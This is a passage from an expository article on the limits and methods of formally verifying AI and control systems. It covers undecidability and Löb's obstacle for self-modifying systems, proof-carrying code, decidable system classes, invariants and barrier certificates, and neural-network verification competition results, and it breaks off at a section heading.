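CSER argues that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The machines designed to be independent of ZFC are consistent with this, but some very small programs are hard to analyse even though nobody designed them to be. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a six-state machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. Whether it halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which is about applying a simple arithmetic rule repeatedly.

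A program can be hard to analyse without being impossible to analyse. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever, though nobody had proved it. All of these cases have since been settled. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a 4,888-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a proof of the conjecture would show that the machine runs forever.

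There is no theorem about how often training produces systems of this kind. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that today's AI models can discuss self-reference better than most people, although nobody had to build it into them. So their designs do not include the self-reference used in the standard independence proofs, but we cannot infer from this what computations a model learns to perform.

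### Are hard programs rare?

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all programs of one standard kind of Turing machine. The algorithm's answers are always correct, and the proportion of n-state programs it gives an answer for approaches 100% as n grows.

Their machines have a tape with a left-hand end, and a machine breaks down if its head moves off that end. As long as a randomly chosen program keeps entering new states, its head is equally likely to move left or right at each step. Such a random walk eventually reaches the end of the tape with probability 1. If the program has many states, this usually happens before any state repeats. The algorithm therefore runs the program until it halts, breaks down or repeats a state, and gives up only if a state repeats.

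The proof does not work if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head has no end to fall off. About 13.5% of large random programs are still easy, because none of their instructions lead to the halting state. In other programming languages, hard cases are common. Sven Köhler, Christian Schindelhauer and Martin Ziegler showed in 2005 that, for a real but minimal language with eight commands, any algorithm for the halting problem fails on at least a fixed proportion of the programs of length n, for infinitely many n.

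The proportion of hard programs therefore depends on how we write and count them. We can also infer little about AI systems from it, because almost all the programs in Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem crash before doing anything useful, and training does not pick programs at random.

### Systems that modify themselves

A system that is safe now may not be safe after it changes its own program. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns a program q into its next version, Φ(q). For certain rules and safety properties, the paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every q, whether q and Φ(q) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property of q.

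The paper concludes from this that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the current one is, but this does not follow. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes the program's outputs for every input except 0. The new version is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

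For other rules, the conclusion is correct. Suppose a program always outputs 1 and stores another program p and an input x. When it modifies itself, it becomes a program that computes the function f described earlier, which outputs 0 if p halts on x within n steps. If 0 is the forbidden output, the original program is safe, but the new version is safe only if p never halts on x. Therefore, no test can decide, for every safe program and every possible change, whether the change preserves safety.

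Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. The filtered interpreter is a counterexample. If nothing can alter the filter, the system will never emit a 0, even if the program behind the filter rewrites itself forever. The filter restricts which changes can affect the output, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to restricted changes.

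Another option is to allow only changes that come with a proof:

1. The current version proposes a new version, with a proof that the new version is safe.
2. A fixed program checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the new version takes over. Otherwise, the current version keeps running.

Every later version is safe if the first version is safe, the checker is sound and no version can bypass it. The system will miss some safe improvements because they have no proof or because it cannot find one. It must also wait for the checker to finish. Otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the new version would act before anyone knew whether it was safe.

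The same paper argues that only another general AI system could supervise a general AI system, so each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. A proof checker avoids this regress. Checking that each step of a proof follows fixed rules is much easier than finding the proof, so a small program can check proofs written by a much more capable system.

### Löb's theorem

Another problem arises if a system has to rely on proofs that its successor has not yet found. Suppose both use the same axioms T, and the successor will take an action whenever it can prove from T that the action is safe. Ideally, before approving the successor, the current system would prove that for every action a, if T proves "a is safe", then a really is safe.

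Let □φ mean "T proves φ". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. This holds for any axioms strong enough to reason about their own proofs in the usual way. The proof has four steps:

1. Use Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a statement ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. Show within T that □ψ implies □φ. If T proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify its own proof of ψ. It therefore proves φ.
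3. Combine this with the assumption □φ → φ. T now proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. Together with □ψ → φ, this gives φ.

The system therefore cannot prove that a successor's proof of an action's safety would be reliable unless it can already prove from T that the action is safe. This means it cannot give general approval to decisions it has not worked through, which are the decisions a more capable successor would mainly be useful for. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, including 0 = 1, T would be inconsistent.

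Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. A system with stronger axioms can prove that weaker axioms are reliable, but each successor would then have to use weaker axioms than the system that built it.

Not every self-modifying system faces this obstacle. The proof that the filtered interpreter never emits a 0 does not depend on how the program behind the filter reasons. In the scheme with a fixed checker, the system's builders can assume that whatever T proves about programs is true, and argue from this that every version will be safe. T cannot prove that assumption, but the system does not have to prove it.

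### No universal auditor

The impossibility argument does show that there can be no universal auditor, meaning an algorithm that always correctly judges arbitrary code to be "safe" or "unsafe". A faster computer or a more intelligent auditor would not change this, as long as the auditor is itself an algorithm. The result matters most when the code comes from an untrusted programmer, who can hide a harmful action behind a computation that is very hard to analyse.

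Alfonseca and colleagues infer that any practical method for deciding whether a machine is harmful must have a positive error rate. But the errors can all be rejections of safe programs, because a sound auditor can reject every program it cannot prove safe and so never approve a harmful one.

Such an auditor can check proofs that someone else has found. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, which works this way. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may access. The developer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer checks that the proof is valid for that exact program, so the user does not need to trust the developer. If someone changes the program along the way, either the check fails or the changed program still obeys the policy.

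Necula and Lee tested the method on programs that decide which network messages an operating system should accept. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the programs then needed no safety checks while running. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs, and this is harder for a trained neural network. A programmer usually has some idea why their code is safe, but the developers of a network may have only its weights and test results.

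## Classes of systems whose safety can be decided

Developers who cannot find a safety proof for a finished system can instead choose a design for which an algorithm is certain to determine whether it is safe. Such designs can have infinitely many states, and some model clocks, valves and vehicles well enough for engineers to use. But adding one variable or dimension often makes reachability undecidable.

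### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. It can reset any clock to zero, and the clock readings determine which moves it may make. For example, the controller of a level crossing may have to close the gate between 1 and 2 seconds after a sensor detects a train. The conditions on these moves compare clocks only with fixed whole numbers, or with fractions that become whole numbers in a smaller unit of time.

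Clock readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, showed that finitely many groups of readings, called regions, are enough to analyse the automaton. A clock's exact reading stops mattering once it passes the largest constant in any condition on that clock. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if the same clocks have passed their largest constants and the remaining clocks agree in three respects:

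- each clock shows the same whole number of time units;
- the same clocks are exactly at a whole number;
- the fractional parts come in the same order.

The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach a whole number next. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, then y reaches 1 before x, and the same is true whenever 0 < x < y < 1. As time passes, all the readings in a region move to the same next region, and they satisfy the same conditions throughout. We can therefore replace exact readings with regions and search the resulting finite automaton.

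In Alur and Dill's example, the conditions compare x with constants up to 2 and y with constants up to 1. This gives 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. For k clocks with largest constants c₁, …, c_k, the number of regions is at most

k! · 2ᵏ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2c_k + 2).

With ten clocks and constants up to 10, this limit is about 10²³. An algorithm can search the regions without storing them all, so reachability is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete because a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks can simulate a Turing machine that uses n tape squares.

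Some questions about timed automata are undecidable. Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary timed automaton accepts every possible timed sequence of events. So if engineers write a safety requirement as a timed automaton, no general method can check that every run of a system meets it.

### Hybrid automata

Many physical quantities do not change at one exact rate. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give the example of a tank in which the water falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on the position of a valve. A rectangular hybrid automaton gives each variable a range of rates like this. Reachability is PSPACE-complete if the automaton obeys two rules:

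- it resets a variable whenever that variable's range of rates changes;
- it never compares two variables that have different ranges of rates.

The proof translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, using two clocks to track the lowest and highest values each variable could have. If the water starts at 10 cm and rises at 1 to 3 cm per second, its depth after t seconds is between 10 + t and 10 + 3t cm. Each limit moves at a constant rate, so a change of units turns it into an ordinary clock. A new rate needs new units, which works if the automaton discards the old value at the same moment. The translation also guarantees that HyTech, a verification tool whose search might otherwise run forever, finishes on these automata.

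Breaking either rule even slightly makes reachability undecidable. Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and then continue without a reset, is enough. So is adding one variable that runs at a constant rate other than 1, if the automaton can compare it with its clocks. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by showing that such automata can simulate two-counter machines, which can carry out any computation.

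A clock can store the count n as 2⁻ⁿ, but counting up then requires halving the stored number and counting down requires doubling it, which ordinary clocks cannot do. A variable with rate 2 makes both possible, because if it and a clock start from 0 together, the clock always shows half the variable's value. A stopwatch can double a time v by running for v, pausing, and running for v again. With either a rate-2 variable or a stopwatch, a clock that never passes 1 can hold a count of any size.

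Other hybrid systems allow much more complicated motion but require more resets. In an o-minimal hybrid system, logical formulas describe the motion and the conditions for switching, and every set of real numbers that the formulas can define consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomial formulas satisfy this requirement, but the sine function over unlimited time does not, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. At every switch, the system must reset all its continuous variables to values in a fixed set, regardless of their previous values.

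Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry proved in 2000 that finitely many regions are enough for these systems too. Since a reset erases everything except the current mode, an algorithm can examine each mode separately and record which switches are possible from it. Reachability is therefore decidable whenever an algorithm can decide whether the formulas are true, as Alfred Tarski's method does for formulas about polynomials.

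### Two dimensions and three

Some systems never reset anything but are decidable because they have too few dimensions. One example is a particle moving in a plane divided into finitely many polygons, with a constant velocity inside each one. Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proved in 1995 that reachability is decidable for these systems, which have "piecewise-constant derivatives". Bournez and Campagnolo report that such systems can simulate Turing machines in three dimensions.

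The planar result holds because the particle's path in the plane cannot cross itself. When the particle returns to an edge between two polygons, its path and a piece of that edge form a closed loop. The points where it returns therefore move along the edge in one direction, as in a spiral. There are only finitely many edges, so a particle that keeps moving eventually crosses the same edges in the same order on every lap.

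One lap moves the particle from position x on an edge to ax + b, where a and b are fixed numbers, so we can calculate all the later positions at once. If the rule is x/2 + 1/4 and the particle starts at 0, it crosses the edge at 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, approaching 1/2, so it will never cross at 0.6. In three dimensions the path can pass over or under itself, so it need not spiral.

A piecewise-affine map divides its domain into finitely many pieces and applies a different linear formula, plus a constant, on each. Points jump instead of moving continuously, so the argument about crossing paths does not apply. Moore's generalised shift, which stores the two halves of a tape in two coordinates, is a piecewise-affine map, so reachability for these maps is already undecidable in two dimensions.

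In one dimension, there is no simple way to store both halves of the tape in the single coordinate so that finitely many linear pieces can update them, but this does not provide an algorithm for deciding reachability. In 2023 Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine proved that reachability is decidable for maps of an interval with two pieces, if no two points have the same image. They described the general two-piece case as a basic problem that had long been open.

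### Linear systems

A linear system multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step, so xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ. The orbit problem is to decide whether such a system, starting at a point x, ever reaches a point y. Ravindran Kannan and Richard Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm that solves it for any number of variables.

The algorithm works because the target usually leaves very few possible times to check. In suitable coordinates, many matrices multiply each coordinate by its own constant λ. If a coordinate starts at 3, doubles at every step and must end at 96, the only possible time is step 5, and we can check whether the other coordinates have the right values then. If λ has magnitude 1, the coordinate's size never changes, so we can't use it to narrow down the times. Then either the motion repeats or number theory limits the possible times.

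A safety requirement usually concerns a region rather than a single point. If the bad states form a plane or a half-space through the origin, whether the state Aⁿx is bad depends only on the number uₙ = c · Aⁿx, where c is a fixed vector. These numbers obey a linear recurrence, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms. The smallest such d is the order of the sequence, which is 2 for the Fibonacci numbers. The Skolem problem is to decide whether uₙ is ever 0, and the positivity problem is to decide whether uₙ is never negative.

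The Skolem and Positivity problems have both been open for decades, a situation the mathematician Terence Tao has called "faintly outrageous" (quoted in Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, 2026). For rational sequences, the Skolem problem is decidable up to order 4. *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) deals with the last order-4 case, in which the numbers may be any algebraic numbers.

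An example from the survey shows why low orders are easier:

uₙ = 50 · 5ⁿ cos(nθ) − 24 · 3ⁿ, where θ is the angle of 4 + 3i.

This sequence has order 3. If uₙ = 0, then cos(nθ) = 0.48 × (3/5)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. Baker's theorem implies that |cos(nθ)| is at least n⁻ᶜ for some constant C that we can calculate. The exponential falls below this bound once n passes a value we can also calculate, so only finitely many terms need checking. For some sequences of order 5, the largest part is a sum of two oscillations. A theorem guarantees that this part eventually outweighs the rest, but it gives no way to calculate from which term onwards, so we do not know how many terms to check.

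Bacik and colleagues also give a sequence of order 6 that nobody can settle:

uₙ = 2(−4 + 7i)ⁿ + 2(−4 − 7i)ⁿ + 4(8 + i)ⁿ + 4(8 − i)ⁿ + n.

The sequence begins 12, 49, 374, 6003. It has been proved to have at most one zero, and none up to n = 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A loop with six variables could compute the sequence and stop at the first zero, but we do not know whether it would ever stop. If both coefficients of 4 are changed to 2, the problem is solvable, and the new sequence is never zero.

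These problems remained open in late 2026. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026) lists the Skolem problem as open from order 5, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) also describes the problem's decidability as open. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) proposes an algorithm for every order, but it depends on an unproved conjecture. *Twisted Rational Zeros* describes an impractical algorithm that relies on a strengthened conjecture about gaps between primes. If that conjecture is false, the algorithm might run forever or give a wrong answer.

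Positivity is decidable up to order 5, or up to order 9 if the recurrence has no repeated roots. An algorithm for order 6 would also compute how closely fractions can approximate certain transcendental numbers, which number theorists consider out of reach. According to the survey, even a proof of undecidability at order 6 would have major consequences for number theory.

Small errors can make these questions easier. Bacik and colleagues report that the Skolem problem becomes decidable in a version that allows for arbitrarily small perturbations. Rounding can make them harder. The exact orbit problem can be decided in polynomial time, but it can become undecidable if the state is rounded to floating-point numbers after each step. A floating-point number is a fixed number of digits multiplied by a power of two. The theoretical model puts no limit on the exponent, so exponents can store an unlimited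 amount of information. Real formats limit the exponent, which leaves finitely many states.

### Networks of width 1

When a ReLU network repeatedly processes its own output, the class of systems it belongs to depends on its width. Bournez and colleagues note that width 3 is enough to simulate a Turing machine from an encoded starting point. In November 2026 they listed the width 2 case as open.

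For networks of width 1, verifying a single pass takes polynomial time, and safety remains decidable even when the output is fed back in with no limit on the number of passes. As the input increases, the output of such a network either never falls or never rises. If a full pass preserves order, a number that rises on the first pass can never fall later, and one that falls can never rise. If a full pass reverses order, two passes preserve it, so the same argument applies to every second value. The path therefore settles towards one point or alternates between two. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so an algorithm can calculate these points exactly and check whether the path enters the bad region on the way.

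### Contracting networks

Wider networks can have equally simple behaviour if they bring points closer together. A map N is contracting if there is a constant c < 1 such that

|N(x) − N(y)| ≤ c |x − y| for all x and y.

In a closed box, every path of such a map converges to the same fixed point p. If the path starts at distance D from p, it is within cᵏD of p after k steps. Suppose the bad region includes its own boundary. There are three cases:

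- If p is in the interior of the bad region, the path eventually enters it, so the system is unsafe.
- If p is outside, at a distance r from the region, the path cannot be in the region once cᵏD < r. An algorithm only has to check the steps before that.
- If p is on the boundary, the path may approach the region forever without entering it, so convergence alone does not settle the question.

For instance, if c = 0.9, D = 1 and r = 0.01, no step from the 44th onwards can be unsafe. To check a whole box of starting points, we can stack copies of the network into one feedforward network and verify the result. This check is decidable, though NP-hard in general.

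The boundary cases are as hard as the Skolem problem. Multiplying the matrix of any linear system by a small enough positive number ε makes the system contracting and changes every term uₙ to εⁿuₙ, which is zero exactly when uₙ is zero. A ReLU network can compute this contracting map, and the plane where the quantity is zero passes through the fixed point. An algorithm that settled every boundary case would therefore solve the Skolem problem. Developers can avoid these cases by requiring a margin between the fixed point and the bad region.

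Limiting a network's weights can also guarantee contraction. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the network stretches distances by at most the product of its weight matrices' largest stretch factors. If this product is below 1, the network is contracting.

Bournez and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases can also be avoided under the weaker condition that a network is non-expansive, meaning that it never increases distances. Non-expansive networks need not converge, since a rotation preserves all distances and can continue forever. They include all contracting networks, so a proof that exact reachability with no time limit is decidable for every non-expansive network would also solve the Skolem problem.

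### What the decidable classes have in common

| Class | Restriction | Reachability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | all clocks run at rate 1; conditions use only constants | decidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Timed automata with a stopwatch | only one stopwatch | undecidable | – |
| Rectangular hybrid automata | reset a variable when its rates change; no comparisons between different rates | decidable | PSPACE-complete |
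| O-minimal hybrid systems | reset everything at each switch; decidable formulas | decidable | depends on the formulas |
| Piecewise-constant derivatives | two dimensions | decidable | – |
| Piecewise-constant derivatives | three dimensions | undecidable | – |
| Piecewise-affine maps | one dimension | open in 2023 | – |
| Piecewise-affine maps | two dimensions | undecidable | – |
| Linear maps, target a point | none | decidable | polynomial time |
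| Linear maps, target a plane (Skolem) | order 4 or less | decidable; open from order 5 | coRP |
| Linear maps, target a half-space (positivity) | order 5 or less | decidable; open from order 6 | – |
| Repeated ReLU networks | width 1 | decidable; open at width 2, undecidable from width 3 | polynomial time for one pass |
| Contracting maps | fixed point not on the boundary of the bad region | decidable | NP for ReLU networks with a fixed c |

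(A problem is in coRP if a randomised algorithm solves it in polynomial time and can be wrong only when the true answer is "no". Here, the algorithm may wrongly report a zero but never misses one.)

In the decidable classes, a system cannot store an unlimited amount of information and also use it to choose what to do next. A clock reading has infinitely many digits, but a timed automaton's conditions depend only on which of finitely many regions the reading falls in. An o-minimal system loses its stored values at every switch, and a contracting map gradually erases them. A linear system can count without limit, for example by adding 1 to a variable at each step, but it follows the same rule whatever the count is. Adding a second rule that applies only when the count is zero would make it more like a counter machine.

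The standard proof of undecidability does not work for a system without a usable tape or counter, but this does not guarantee that an algorithm exists. For linear recurrences of order 5, for example, nobody has found either an algorithm that always works or a way to embed a Turing machine.

### What a contracting controller gives up

The guarantee applies only if the controller and the vehicle it steers are contracting as a single system. Contraction suits a thermostat or a hovering drone, which should return to the same state after any disturbance. It does not suit a robot that must park in one of two bays depending on where it started, because all paths of a contracting system end at the same point. An outside signal could tell the robot which bay to use, but the signal would have to stay on to keep the robot there.

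The system also loses information about its earlier states. With c = 0.9, two states that start at opposite ends of a range are less than 1/256 of that range apart after 53 steps, too close for an 8-bit sensor to distinguish reliably. A controller that must keep an instruction for an hour needs to store it somewhere else, and the verification must then cover that memory too.

Some evidence suggests that the loss can be small in practice. In 2018 John Miller and Moritz Hardt trained recurrent networks whose memory is contracting for every input. These often performed about as well as unrestricted networks on benchmark tasks such as modelling text and music. Miller and Hardt also proved that a feedforward network that reads only recent inputs can closely approximate such a network. Their results suggest that those tasks needed little long-term memory, though an agent working on a project for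 days may need more.

Systems that always come to rest can still do complicated computations if they are not contracting. In a symmetric Hopfield network, the connection between two neurons has the same weight in both directions. An energy function decreases as the network runs, so the network always settles, but different starting points can lead to different final states. Bournez and Campagnolo report that these networks can simulate recurrent networks with any fixed number of binary neurons. Since a Hopfield network must settle, this can apply only to computations that end. The settling time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

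## Certificates that prove a particular system safe

A system outside these decidable classes may still be safe for a simple reason. A certificate is a finite object that expresses such a reason in a form an algorithm can check. The most common kind is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave.

Let F be the rule that takes each state to the next. A set I of states proves the system safe if it meets three conditions:

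- every starting state is in I;
- if x is in I, then so is F(x);
- no bad state is in I.

By induction, the first two conditions imply that every state of every run is in I, and the third then implies that no run reaches a bad state. The second condition concerns a single step, so checking it once is enough for runs of any length.

### A controller with two neurons

Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and a small neural network chooses a steering correction u at each step:

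x′ = x + 0.5u + d, where u = −ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(−x − 0.2).

Here d is a disturbance, such as wind, that can take any value from −0.1 to 0.1 at each step. The vehicle starts somewhere in [−1, 1], and any state with |x| > 1.5 is unsafe. There are three cases to check:

- If x is between 0.2 and 1, only the first neuron is on. Then u = 0.2 − x, so x′ = 0.5x + 0.1 + d, which lies between 0.1 and 0.7.
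- If x is between −1 and −0.2, only the second neuron is on, and by symmetry x′ lies between −0.7 and −0.1.
- If x is between −0.2 and 0.2, both neurons are off. Then x′ = x + d, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

In every case x′ is in [−1, 1], so this interval is an invariant and the vehicle never becomes unsafe. The proof covers every sequence of disturbances for unlimited time, whereas a simulation of a million steps would cover only one sequence. The proof also works even though the system is not contracting. When both neurons are off, two nearby states stay the same distance apart.

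The set of starting states is not always an invariant, even if the system is safe. If the vehicle starts in [−0.3, 0.3], one step can take it to 0.35. The larger interval [−0.4, 0.4] is an invariant, because a step from 0.4 leads at most to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Much of the work in finding a certificate is enlarging the set until the system cannot leave it, without including a bad state.

### Safe systems without a usable invariant

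Every safe system has at least one invariant, the set of all states it can reach. For a universal system, though, this set can be so complicated that no algorithm can check the three conditions.

If safety is undecidable for a class of systems, then for any kind of invariant that an algorithm can list and check, such as a finite union of boxes, some safe systems in the class have no invariant of that kind. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide safety by running the system while searching through the possible invariants. If the system were unsafe, the run would eventually show it, and if it were safe, the search would eventually find an invariant.

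Searching for invariants is therefore sound but incomplete. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe even though no set of the chosen kind can prove it. The developer can then try another kind of set or change the system.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

If a system moves continuously according to ẋ = f(x), there is no next step to check. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed using a function B, called a barrier certificate, with three properties:

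- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every bad state;
- ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 at every state.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes along the system's path. Since B never rises, it cannot go from zero or less to a positive value, so the system never reaches a bad state. This proof does not require solving the differential equation. If f and B are polynomials, a form of optimisation called sum-of-squares programming can search for B.

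For systems that move in steps, it is enough that B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. In the steering example, B(x) = x² − 1 works because it is at most 0 at the start, more than 1.25 at every unsafe state, and at most 0.7² − 1 = −0.51 after a step from [−1, 1]. Requiring B never to rise would be too strict, because a disturbance can move the vehicle from 0 to 0.1, which raises B.

A Lyapunov function V is a similar certificate for stability. It is zero at the point where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path, so each region where V(x) ≤ c is also an invariant.

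### Calculating what a network can output

For a controller with thousands of neurons, we cannot go through the cases by hand. Interval bound propagation, the method in Agarwal's experiment, calculates bounds on the output one layer at a time. Applied to the steering example on all of [−1, 1], it gives

- values from 0 to 0.8 for each neuron;
- values from −0.8 to 0.8 for u;
- values from −1.5 to 1.5 for x′.

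The true range of x′ is −0.7 to 0.7. The calculated bounds are correct but too loose to show that [−1, 1] is an invariant, because the method treats x and u as independent. In fact, the controller always steers left when the vehicle is far to the right.

Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem into parts. Here, we can divide [−1, 1] into five intervals of length 0.4. If x is between 0.6 and 1, then u is between −0.8 and −0.4, so interval propagation puts x′ between 0.1 and 0.9. The bounds for the other four intervals are also inside [−1, 1], which completes the proof. For larger networks, the algorithm often divides the problem by whether a neuron is on or off. The search always ends because there are finitely many on–off patterns, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them.

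Linear bound propagation keeps track of how u depends on x. If z lies between −1.2 and 0.8, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.4(z + 1.2)

for any α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, these bounds give x′ ≤ 0.8x + 0.3, which can be as large as 1.1, so the proof fails. With α = 1, they give x′ ≤ 0.3x + 0.4, which is at most 0.7. The lower bound follows by symmetry, so one calculation proves the invariant without dividing the interval. Every α gives a valid bound, so a program can try different values without any risk of proving something false.

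### From Reluplex to current tools

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, which extended a standard method for linear inequalities to ReLU networks. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. They tested Reluplex mainly on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons. Some properties took days to check, and some checks never finished.

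In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Four tools solved all of another benchmark, which turns 100 random logic formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, using a construction inspired by Reluplex. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but these results show that many instances are manageable.

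The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts α automatically to tighten them. The field is growing. The 2026 results list 13 tools, while the previous year's contest had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

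| Benchmark | What the tools check | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | class of a sentence after rewording | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 | class of an image after pixel changes | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | class of an image after pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | class of an image after pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
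| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov function for a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |

These rates do not measure what share of all networks the tools could verify. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude questions that a simple method could answer. Size alone does not determine difficulty, since the transformers are tiny compared with VGG16, but some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change.

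Most of the image benchmarks concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an image must not change the class the network assigns to it. Bollig explains that researchers choose such properties because nobody can formally define a picture of a dog. If they had such a definition, they would probably not need a neural network to recognise one.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to language, but its proofs cover only a small classifier. A separate language model, which is not verified, turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers for the classifier to read. For each sentence, the classifier must give the right answer at every point in a box that contains several rewordings. It failed somewhere in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though the points where it failed may not correspond to any real sentence.

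Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one such network that correctly classified 83.5% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 was 57.2% accurate, with proofs for 35.5% of the images.

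### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT for 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but had 10 penalties on other benchmarks. Few of the transformer questions have known counterexamples, so they are a poor test of whether the extra proofs are right.

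It is easy to check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but harder to check a claimed proof, because most tools report only "safe". Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as in proof-carrying code. Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs with rounding, so a proof may fail for inputs very close to the boundary of a property.

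### How far this is from frontier models

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. The competition's transformer-based image classifiers have at most 76,000. Leading AI companies generally do not publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

Memory is one practical limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard tools must hold a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single accelerator. They adapt methods for training large models to spread this data over several accelerators.

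*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. At a distance of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with one safety margin and 40% with a larger one. Sampling had exposed some false certificates with the smaller margin but none with the larger. This is evidence that the method works, but it isn't a proof, because the margin was chosen by testing.

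Even a perfect result of this kind would cover only one token after one prompt or its close neighbours. To show that a model never helps with a cyberattack, a developer would need a formal definition of such help and a proof that covers every possible conversation.

### Controllers in a loop

A separate competition covers neural networks that control a physical system, such as a car or a drone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers.

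In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tools must show that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. All four tools succeeded, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds of computing time. A drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. The tool CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, while JuliaReach could not verify it for the full set of starting states.

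Nobody fully solved a benchmark in which a spacecraft must keep to a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another spacecraft. The tools calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in after each short interval, and each calculation adds some error to the next. Simulations looked safe, but the bounds that one tool, CORA, calculated for the spacecraft's position kept growing until they were useless.

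Every benchmark has a time limit of 40 seconds or less. An invariant would remove both the limit and the accumulation of errors, because it needs to be checked over only one step, but somebody has to find it first. Verification time also depends on the controller. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot that avoids an obstacle, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to behave well over whole sets of states.

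### Certificates produced by training

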